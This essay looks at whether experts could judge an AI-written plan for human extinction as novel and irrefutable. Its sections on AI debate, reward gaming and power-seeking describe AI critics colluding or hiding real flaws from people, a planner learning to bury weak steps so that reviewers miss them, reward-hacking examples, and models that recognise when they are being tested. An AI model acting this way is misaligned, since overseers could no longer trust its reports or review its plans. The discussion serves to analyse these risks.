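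Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't see those conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which relays the reply, found no public evidence that settles who was first or how Claude came to flag the system. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, but he thinks it more plausible that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part than the company suggests.

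According to the company's own technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but the human authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Some biologists also objected to the word "discovery", according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). They argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real work is finding out what it does.

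So the system was new to the published literature and to most biologists, but a group in Copenhagen apparently already knew about it, which nobody could have learned by searching journals. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

An extinction plan would be even harder to certify as novel. Biologists normally want to publish what they find, and Mestre had good reason to come forward. But someone who had thought of a workable way to kill everyone would have good reason to keep quiet, as would a government that had secretly studied one. The more dangerous a plan is, the less a search of published work can establish whether someone had already thought of it.

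Researchers can take some precautions against a model copying its answers. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic had Claude design proteins that bind to chosen targets. It took two of the targets from a recent competition so that Claude couldn't draw on successful designs in its training data or online, and it required Claude to check that all its designs were original. This works because researchers can keep setting new targets. They can't do that for extinction, because the goal is always the same and people have written about it for decades.

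Judges could reasonably claim only that the plan doesn't appear in anything they searched and that none of the experts they asked had seen it. That would probably be enough to show that defenders hadn't prepared for it, since a plan that someone had kept secret wouldn't have helped them prepare. It would be weaker evidence that the AI had thought of the plan on its own, because traces of the idea might have reached the model through its training data or its users.

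### Novel and non-novel weapons

AI companies already have to decide how much novelty matters. Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for models that could help people make non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help them make novel weapons. The lower threshold implies that known methods can be dangerous when AI helps people who couldn't use them before. The higher one reflects a further worry that existing vaccines, detectors and treaties may not cover novel weapons.

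In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Although neither threshold is about extinction, these decisions show that Anthropic takes the danger from known weapons seriously while it doesn't think its models can contribute enough to new ones.

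The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. One reason to share his doubt is that novel weapon designs are hard to test. Examiners can check a model's answers about a known weapon against what specialists already know, and laboratory trials can measure whether AI helps novices follow established procedures. But there is no known answer to compare a truly novel design with, and nobody can responsibly build the weapon to see whether it works. Examiners can test related skills and infer from them how well a model could design a novel weapon, which is reasonable while those skills and the ability to design weapons improve together. If the ability to design weapons suddenly improved much faster, the tests could miss it, particularly since some models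 now recognise when they are being tested.

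## What it means that nobody can refute a plan

Suppose an AI has produced a plan for killing everyone, and the experts agree that it is new. The test then requires that nobody can refute it. That sounds like a judgement on the plan, but it may only tell us about the critics. People could truthfully say "nobody has refuted it" about a plan in any of these states:

| State | What has happened | Does it support the test? |
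|---|---|---|
| Sound | Critics checked every step and established that the plan would work | Yes |
| Unrefuted | Competent critics understood the plan, attacked it and found no fatal flaw | Yes, but how much depends on the critics and how hard they tried |
| Unevaluable | Critics couldn't follow the plan well enough to judge it | No |
| Vague | The plan leaves out too much for anyone to attack it | No |
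| Unexamined | No competent critic has seriously tried | No |

GPT-4's list of seven ways to take power was vague, and most of the scenarios that people posted on LessWrong and then deleted went unexamined. The obvious remedy is to ask for more detail or find better critics.

A plan that nobody can evaluate is harder to deal with. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. They couldn't refute this design or one for a useless box of pipes, so a design doesn't pass just because they can't refute it.

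An unrefuted plan may also turn out to be bad. Before Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in the HAWK signature scheme, nobody had broken the scheme as far as the public knew. A claim that nobody can refute a plan should therefore come with a date, a list of who tried and a rough estimate of how long they spent.

### Who "nobody" is

It means very little that laypeople can't refute a plan. Most people couldn't say what was wrong with a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, but a physicist could reject it at once because it would have to create energy from nothing.

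Specialists are better critics, but a plan for extinction would probably draw on several subjects. A biologist might find nothing wrong with the biology and a transport expert nothing wrong with the transport, each assuming that someone else had checked the rest. The specialists would have to examine the whole plan together, including how its parts fit together.

By late 2026, specialists working without AI were no longer the best available critics in some fields. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of test problems that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, built with a colleague. They asked other physicists for real, unpublished results, so that no AI could have memorised the answers. Each problem would take a leading human physicist about a day. In September, the best models could solve about 60% of them. When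 the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

The organisers gave Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong on the rest. According to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article from a Chinese popular science outlet, Astra replied that it was right and the humans were wrong, and pointed out well-hidden errors in several of their solutions. After the physicists rechecked them, Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50.

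These physicists had missed mistakes in their own solutions to problems in their field, but they could confirm the mistakes once Astra had pointed them out. If people declared an extinction plan irrefutable today without asking the strongest available AI to attack it, they might well miss a flaw that it would have found. But the physics problems were well-defined calculations with definite answers, and a plan for extinction would be much messier.

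Some researchers hope to make AI critics more useful by having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a less capable judge. The judge only has to recognise a flaw when one side points it out, rather than find it alone. The physics episode is somewhat encouraging, although Astra was defending its own answers and had no AI opponent.

Yudkowsky doubts that this would work with very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that AIs set against each other might learn to cooperate in ways that harm us. An AI asked to check another's design might approve a dangerous one in return for a share of the gains. In the test, an AI critic might hide a flaw to make the plan look stronger, or invent one to make people feel safe. People can guard against an invented flaw by checking the reason the AI gives, but they have no such protection if it finds a real flaw and doesn't report it.

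### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists have already had to refute one possible route to extinction. During the Second World War, some of those working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another. These reactions would heat the surrounding air and set off more reactions, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

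Three of the project's scientists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, set out the calculations in a 1946 report. They compared how fast nuclear reactions would add energy to a region of very hot air with how fast that region would lose energy as its electrons gave off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape. If the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature, the fire would go out by itself.

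Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that every collision between two nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. Even on that assumption, the losses always exceeded the gains.

The margin between energy losses and gains shrank as the temperature rose, and at the highest temperatures analyzed, the losses were only around twice the gains. But reaching those temperatures would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering. In a large enough volume of hot air, the electrons would also lose extra energy to the light passing through it, which would help stop the reaction.

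The report allowed for a remote possibility that the atmosphere could burn in a less simple way than the one it had analysed. It also noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It ended by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

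Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, finds that ending "less than reassuring". He compares it with the 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for further research. He presents the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as going ahead despite the physicists' caveat, but their report dates from 1946. The worry and the early calculations did come before the test.

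Even with its caveats, this was a good refutation. It gave a specific reason why the fire would go out, which other physicists could check, and it didn't depend on the details of any particular bomb. The scientists had assumed the worst about nitrogen, so it didn't matter much that they didn't know how it really behaved. The designers of Castle Bravo did the opposite when they assumed that one of their lithium isotopes would be inert.

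The case was also unusually simple. It depended on one physical process, and showing that the process would stop was enough to refute it. A plan with many steps gives critics more to attack, but the planner may be able to replace a step that fails. Refuting one version then doesn't refute the next, unless critics can show that every version needs something impossible.

### The expert who was sure it wouldn't work

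Admiral William Leahy taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and later presided over the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As Nielsen recounts, Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb project was the biggest fool thing the country had ever done. He added, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

A panel of experts like Leahy would have rejected the plan for the atomic bomb. His training was in conventional explosives, which work by chemical reactions. A nuclear bomb works by splitting atomic nuclei, so experience with conventional explosives couldn't tell him whether one was possible. He told Truman the bomb wouldn't work and cited his expertise, but gave no physical reason why the chain reaction would fail.

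The test should therefore depend on the reason a critic gives, not on how confident the critic is. Calling a plan absurd, or saying that things like this never work, doesn't refute it. A written reason lets somebody else discover that an expert is wrong, though requiring one can seem unfair to experts, whose instincts are often good even when they can't explain them. If Leahy had been required to write down which step of the chain reaction would fail, a nuclear physicist could have corrected him before the bomb went off.

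### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs that mathematicians accept even though hardly anyone has read them, but people can't check an extinction plan in the same way.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns many-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The distance between two corners of such a shape is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, and the shape's diameter is the largest of these distances. Hirsch originally asked whether a shape with *n* flat faces in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that some shapes exceed this limit. That left the weaker, polynomial version, which held that some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the diameter of every such shape.

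Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public group project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove this version and did neither. But checking OpenAI's answer took very little human effort, because the company supplied a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Huiberts admitted not having looked at the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate.

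People can be sure that a proof is right before they understand it, if a computer has checked it. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician and Claude produced in November, runs to about 17 million lines of code, according to 果壳, and nobody needs to follow all of them to trust the result. If nobody could follow an extinction plan, nobody could evaluate it, because no program can check whether it would work in the real world.

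Even with proofs, a computer can't do all the checking. OpenAI also gave a committee of five experts a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee held the proof back from publication while checking it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

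The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Douglas and colleagues explained in their statement of 25 November that a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but the hard part is determining whether it proves the theorem its makers announced.

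Similarly, reviewers of an extinction plan might confirm that every step follows from the one before but overlook that the last step leaves some people alive. They would then have confirmed a plan for a catastrophe that falls short of the extinction the test requires.

A theorem can also be correct but a poor guide to practice, and the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture has limited practical importance. The conjecture matters to computer scientists because of the simplex method, which solves optimization problems by moving, in theory, from corner to corner of one of these shapes. If the shortest route is sometimes enormously long, the method must sometimes be slow. But Huiberts points out that the software people use is "full of special tricks and dark floating-point magic" and doesn't stay on the exact corners. The smallest shape in OpenAI's construction also has about 10 to the power of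 10¹⁹ dimensions, far more than any real problem would involve.

A plan for extinction would depend almost entirely on facts like those about the software. It would have to make assumptions about how quickly governments react, how often machines break down, and whether anyone lives in a place the planner overlooked. Critics can check that a plan is consistent by reading it, but they can't find out that way whether its assumptions are true.

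### What happened when people carried out AI's ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much experts miss when they judge an AI's idea on paper. The experiment started with research ideas about language models, some written by human experts and others generated by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had scored the ideas on paper and rated the AI's higher.

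Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics, and 19 people got a human idea while 24 got one from the AI. The researchers could change experimental details but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

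| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas ended up with lower average scores, but when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the final difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to determine which were better, but the AI's advantage on paper disappeared once people tried the ideas. In most cases, an idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its score after it was tried.

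There is reason to be cautious about an AI's plan that looks good to experts, because language models are very good at sounding competent, and a reader may mistake this for a good idea. One participant got an idea so vague that they had to invent the details of the method, and the organisers dropped the project. A reader who fills such gaps without noticing may approve a plan that the AI never supplied.

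But the experiment is only a rough guide to the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may well produce ideas that survive better. The experts who read the ideas on paper were also scoring them, not looking for a reason each one must fail. Critics who spent months attacking a plan for extinction would probably catch more. Still, some problems can't be reliably found on paper and appear only when somebody tries to carry out the plan.

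### Proof of concept or get out

Computer security has a norm for dealing with this problem, which can be paraphrased as "proof of concept or get out". Someone who argues that a system has a flaw gets no credit, however convincing the argument, until they have made an attack work. The attack should ideally be on a real product, but a toy program is enough.

Supporters of the norm say it is far too easy to invent an attack that a competent engineer would believe. Newcomers are often surprised by how many of their attacks almost work. The people who built the system expected attackers, and an attack that looks fine on paper usually fails because of a small technical detail its inventor had never heard of. A demonstration also shows defenders what to fix. Without one, they may spend time on a flaw that doesn't exist or choose a remedy that doesn't address the real one.

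By this standard, an AI that has written an extinction plan has done very little. We should expect its plan, like the newcomer's attack, to fail on a detail that neither the AI nor its critics knew about.

This is a strong argument against being too impressed by a plan on paper, but it only partly applies here. Attacks on software often fail because engineers anticipated them. Nobody would have anticipated a truly novel plan, though people would respond once they noticed something was wrong.

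The more obvious difficulty is that nobody should demonstrate this plan, because a successful demonstration would kill everyone. Requiring a proof of concept has a drawback even in ordinary security. It excludes suspected flaws that aren't real, but it also misses real flaws that nobody has exploited yet. A software company can often repair those later, which would be impossible after human extinction.

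Researchers could still test harmless parts of the problem. They can look for weaknesses in a small test version of a digital signature scheme, as Anthropic did with HAWK, or for deceptive behaviour in a small model. This would be better than arguing about everything in the abstract, but it wouldn't show whether the parts work together, and long plans often fail because they don't. A more reasonable rule would be for people to admit they are unsure about whatever they can't safely demonstrate.

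### Is checking easier than planning?

The test assumes that people can judge a plan they couldn't have thought of. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a way to train AI on human feedback, disagree about how far this is true, even though Christiano also thinks powerful AI has a good chance of taking control from humanity.

Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* is about plans for "pivotal acts", meaning drastic actions that would protect humanity from dangerous AI. If people can't already perform such an act, an AI's plan for it must depend on something the AI has worked out and they haven't. The plan would also be carried out in a world that people only partly understand, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything it would do. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" if people need that check to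 make the plan safe. He adds that an AI might be trying to fool them, and that they couldn't fully check the plans of a hostile human as intelligent as they are either.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He also expects AI systems to help spot problems in ideas and suggest changes well before those systems become catastrophically dangerous, in which case people wouldn't have to do the checking alone.

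Many everyday examples support Christiano. It can take months to write a scientific paper and only a few hours to see that it is bad. Confirming Astra's corrections was easier for the physicists than finding the errors would have been. But whole scientific fields have built on results that later turned out to be wrong, even though many experts had read the papers. Checking seems easiest when the subject has a precise mathematical description or when a quick experiment can be run.

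That limits how much Christiano's point helps the test. Engineers find it easy to verify a new engine partly because they can switch it on. Deciding from the drawings alone whether it would run for ten years would be much harder, and critics of an extinction plan would likewise have only the written plan to judge.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't fully apply here either, because it is about approving a plan for saving the world. People who approve such a plan have to be confident that it has no disastrous side effects, so they have to think about everything it might do. Refuting a plan for ending the world only requires finding one thing that would stop it, which people might manage without understanding the rest. A physicist, for example, can reject a perpetual motion machine without tracing every gear.

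Even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody could certify a superintelligence's plan as sound, critics might still be able to refute a bad one. The test would then work reasonably well for plans that people can mostly follow. It would work worst for a plan that relied on science nobody knew, as a design for an air conditioner would have in the thirteenth century. Critics couldn't refute such a plan, and they couldn't tell whether that was because it was brilliant or because it was nonsense.

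## Whether being unable to evaluate a plan is evidence of danger

The conclusion people should draw from a plan they can't evaluate depends on the plan's purpose. If an AI says its plan would kill everyone, people need to know whether it would work, and a plan nobody can fault may still have a well-hidden flaw. If the plan is for curing cancer, they need to know whether it is safe to carry out, because a plan nobody can follow may cure cancer but also do something terrible.

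### What it is worth when critics find nothing

If critics attack a lethal plan and find no flaw, how much this should change someone's confidence that it would work depends on two quantities. The prior is the probability that person gave to the plan working before the critics tried. The likelihood ratio is the probability that critics would find no flaw if the plan would work, divided by the probability that they would find none if it would not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

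In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 plans like this one would work, so the prior is 1%. The critics reject 90% of the flawed plans and none of the sound ones, so the 10 sound plans survive along with 99 of the 990 flawed ones. A surviving plan therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of working, or about 9%. The likelihood ratio is 10, because a sound plan always survives and a flawed one survives one time in ten.

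Other critics would give different results:

| Critics | Sound plans that survive (of 10) | Flawed plans that survive (of 990) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a surviving plan would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of flawed plans and never reject a sound one | 10 | 99 | 10 | about 9% |
| Catch 20% of flawed plans and never reject a sound one | 10 | 792 | 1.25 | about 1.25% |
| Catch 90% of flawed plans but also reject 30% of sound ones | 7 | 99 | 7 | about 6.6% |

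If good critics find no flaw in a plan, the probability that it would kill everyone rises from 1% to 9%. That is alarming, but the plan would still probably fail. If weak critics find no flaw, the probability hardly changes. If the critics can't follow the plan at all, a flawed plan is as likely to survive their review as a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

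The critics in the last row sometimes reject a sound plan, as Admiral Leahy did when he was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Their approval is therefore slightly weaker evidence that a plan would work, and a plan they reject isn't necessarily harmless. They would reject 3 sound plans along with 891 flawed ones, so a rejected plan still has about a 0.3% chance of working.

People often consider only how good the critics are and forget the prior, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* gives a medical example in which about 73% of people with tuberculosis have a positive X-ray. A positive result is strong evidence of the disease, yet under 0.3% of the people who get one are infected, because so few people have tuberculosis.

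Nobody knows the right prior for an AI's extinction plan, and 1% might be far too high. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to giving every frightening possibility at least a 1% chance. It notes that the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is less than one in a million, and argues that large systems often push probabilities towards 0 or 1 in the same way. The objection to a guaranteed minimum is sound, although coins are a poor model of a plan because a planner chooses steps that it expects to work. People who agree about the critics can therefore still disagree about the plan if they start from different priors. Someone who starts at one in a million should end at about one in 100,000 after the good critics have failed, and could reasonably remain unworried.

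More critics help if they make different mistakes. If a second panel, as good as the first and with independent errors, also found no flaws, the probability would rise from 9% to about 50%. But if both panels learned the subject from the same textbooks and would miss the same flaws, the second panel's result adds no evidence.

### One survivor out of a hundred

An AI can write plans much faster than experts can attack them, so it might submit many. Suppose it submits 100 flawed plans to the good critics, who have a 0.9 chance of catching each one. On average ten will survive, and the chance that the critics catch all 100 is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000.

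We would then learn very little from an announcement that a plan had survived about whether the AI can find one that works, since an AI that could never find one would also have produced survivors. The earlier figure of 9% depends on 1 in 100 of the AI's plans being sound, and we can't confirm that from a survivor picked from a large batch. People would need to know how many plans the AI had submitted and what happened to the rest. A company that wanted to impress or frighten the public could show the survivor without mentioning the other 99.

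Giving the plans that survive to a second panel of critics would help, but even if that panel's mistakes were independent of the first's, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 flawed plans got past both.

The AI might also get better at passing the review without getting better at planning. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives two harmless examples of systems that earned their reward without doing what the researchers wanted. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They wanted another to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick when the system let go. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall over.

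If developers rewarded an AI whenever critics failed to fault its plans, it could similarly learn to hide weak steps in the parts that critics understand least. Suppose 60% of its flawed plans then got past the good critics, instead of 10%. A surviving plan would have only about a 1.7% chance of working, even though the critics were as skilled as before. Developers would have to keep the final critics out of the AI's training, and even then the AI might have learned tricks that work on critics in general.

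### When a missing refutation is evidence

Someone who says that a plan must work because nobody has disproved it is making an appeal to ignorance. Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* defines this fallacy as treating a claim as true simply because nobody has proved it false, or as false because nobody has proved it true. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) gives the example of a medieval argument that God exists because nobody has ever proved otherwise. It would be equally persuasive to argue that God doesn't exist because nobody has ever proved that God does. Likewise, a believer in the plan could say that nobody has shown it would fail, and a sceptic could say that nobody has shown it would work.

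In *Arguing from Ignorance* (1998), the philosopher Jonathan Adler thinks such arguments persuade people because of an extra step in the middle. They go from "nobody has proved the claim false" to "it is possible" to "it is reasonable to believe it." But "possible" is ambiguous. If nobody has refuted a plan, it might work for all anyone knows, but this only describes what people don't know. It doesn't show that a way to kill everyone exists, any more than forgetting whether a door is locked shows that it will open.

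But a missing refutation is sometimes real evidence. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some arguments of this form are legitimate when treated as a matter of probability, and that the textbook fallacies are merely weak. Scientists often draw conclusions from negative results. A lack of known serious side effects is a good reason to think a drug fairly safe if it has gone through large, careful trials, but it is no evidence at all if nobody has run a trial.

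*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives an example of how to tell the difference. A shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell, can't smell one. This suggests that the shop has none, unless the shopper's nose isn't working. The shopper sniffs a mandarin to check.

Organisers of a review could test their critics in the same way. They could mix in harmless plans, perhaps for bridges or satellites, that contain known flaws, and count how many of those flaws the critics catch. That would replace the invented 90% with a measured figure. The figure might overstate the critics' ability, though, because planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws in a plan that uses unfamiliar science.

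### "We can't know, so it will be fine"

The same mistakes appear in the wider argument about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. When printing and fossil fuels were new, he wrote, nobody had much idea what they would bring. He considered extinction by AI a distant possibility, but said the same of every other future anyone can imagine, and he thought people who argue themselves into worrying about it have fallen for "an illusion of predictability". He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

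Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy he named is to argue that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better argument that Cowen might have meant, and rejected three candidates.

One argument against worrying is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so we should start from a very low base rate. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but concluding that the ship was nothing to worry about would be odd. The base rate also depends on what people compare AI with. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But by Alexander's count, about a dozen human-like species have given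 rise to cleverer successors, and the successors wiped them out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%.

Another candidate is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so it must be unlikely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago. But listing more possibilities doesn't make the ship safer, because they needn't be equally likely or equally specific. The last candidate is that people should treat an unproven danger as zero. Alexander compared this to early statements that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, made before anyone had studied whether it could.

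These are good objections to the fallacy, but Cowen's actual position is better than that. Alexander's long quotation leaves out several passages in which Cowen explains himself. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely". He supported work on alignment, had funded some of it, and expected AI to cause great upheaval. His main reason for going ahead was that the unusually stable world most Americans had lived in was ending with or without AI, so no option would keep things as they were. He also thought that AI might bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that it was better for America to lead than China. Two months later, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too ready to give the state more power over a risk that was far from certain.

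That is a reasonable kind of argument about which uncertain path to take. Its weakness is that Cowen expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is itself a prediction about the long-term effects of a radical technology. Unlikely scenarios can also add up. If there were fifty separate ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 1% chance of being the one that happens, the chance of extinction would be 50%. So showing that any one plan will probably fail lowers the estimate of total risk less than it might seem to.

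Alexander's essay is also weak where it says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, because the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as does his own list of aliens. (He doesn't claim total uncertainty about AI, and gave extinction a 33% chance.) Extinction gets 50% if the options are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, but a third if the options are that AI kills us, rules us or serves us and one considers all three equally likely.

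### "We can't know, so we are doomed"

The opposite error is to treat ignorance as a reason to expect disaster. Yudkowsky came close to it in a conversation with Aryeh Englander, which appears in a footnote to Rob Bensinger's 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Yudkowsky argued that people can't "milk uncertainty for a chance of good outcomes", just as someone who doesn't know how to aim a rocket shouldn't expect a 50% chance of hitting the Moon. The less people trust arguments about the future, he said, the more they should expect a randomly arranged solar system, and almost no random arrangement has humans in it. He offered this as an aid to intuition and said it wasn't a fully valid argument.

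Yudkowsky is right about the rocket, because we know that hitting the Moon takes precise aim. Englander objected that people might also be wrong to compare AI with a rocket. This added uncertainty can lower the estimated risk. Suppose someone's own theory implies a 95% chance of extinction and rival theories imply 10%. If that person thinks the rivals have a 40% chance of being right, their overall estimate falls from 95% to 61%.

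Yudkowsky answered that optimists turn up whether or not a problem is hopeless, so their presence shouldn't reassure anyone. In the terms of the earlier example, the existence of optimists has a likelihood ratio close to 1. His argument is fair, but it doesn't apply to optimists who have good evidence, which deserves the same scrutiny as Yudkowsky's.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the appeal to random arrangements. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains it with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

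- If you choose the two ends of the chord at random, the chance is 1/3.
- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2.
- If you choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method is random, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Likewise, nobody can say what share of possible futures or possible AI goals would be deadly without specifying how one gets picked.

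One commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any method of counting. The essay's writer called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse, the writer noted, very few would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces clever animals with legs. The writer accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks this evidence gets weaker the less the count resembles the way people build AI. We don't know how hard it is to make a process that reliably produces AIs that won't kill us, and the writer is equally sceptical of people who are certain that it will go well.

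### Is a useful plan safe if nobody can follow it?

Bensinger's essay contains a more careful argument about plans that people might actually want to carry out. His example of a goal is a fast-running emulation of a whole human brain on a computer, which is far beyond what people can build now. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The goal is so hard that a successful plan usually has to acquire a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
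2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
3. People are made of usable material and depend on food, water, air and sunlight, all of which are resources. They are also a threat, because they could build a rival AI.
4. Therefore, if someone took a random plan from all those that would achieve the goal, weighting them by length, and carried it out, it would very probably kill everyone.
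5. Current methods are on track to produce AIs whose plans are more like random ones than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans.

Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the task itself. Even a plan with no author would probably be deadly, so the plan doesn't have to come from an AI that hates anyone.

The first premise is plausible, since powerful technology usually has more than one use. The next two are less secure. Gathering resources may help a plan succeed, but that doesn't mean the plan must take everything people need to live. A project to emulate a brain might need a lot of electricity and computer chips without needing all the farmland on Earth. Bensinger recognised this gap in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which he wrote a few weeks later. He says that many goals have to favour means that kill everyone, and that it isn't enough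 for them to favour the same means.

Thorstad makes the same point about AIs that have goals. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, something can be useful to an AI without the AI doing whatever it takes to get it. This matters a great deal when an AI with several aims chooses the plan. It doesn't refute Bensinger's claim about random plans, because those aren't chosen with any moral concerns in mind.

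### Trained AIs don't draw plans at random

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on why AIs might seek power, answered Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). Turner argues that any claim about what most plans would do assumes some way of choosing among them. Weighting plans by their length, for example, already assumes something about how the AI thinks. An AI that strongly dislikes lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both have the same goal and live in the same world.

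Turner agrees that the world limits the choice of plans. If there is no safe way to achieve a goal, the danger is in the task, whoever does the planning. If safe ways are easy to find, any danger comes from the planner. Most goals probably lie somewhere between, where ruling out dangerous plans makes success less likely. Researchers call that loss the alignment tax. The world determines the size of this tax, but the planner still chooses whether to accept it. Turner allows that an AI trained very hard to succeed might choose dangerous plans by default, partly because there are so many of them, so he doesn't conclude that powerful AI is safe.

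A commenter defended Bensinger with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Anyone who shuts the door will find close to half the gas on each side, because very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% on one side. In principle, a very fast device could open and close the door to let particles through in only one direction, but the count of arrangements still explains well what happens when an ordinary person shuts it. The commenter thought the count of plans might be an equally good first explanation of why AI would go wrong, and said that neither side had shown whether it was.

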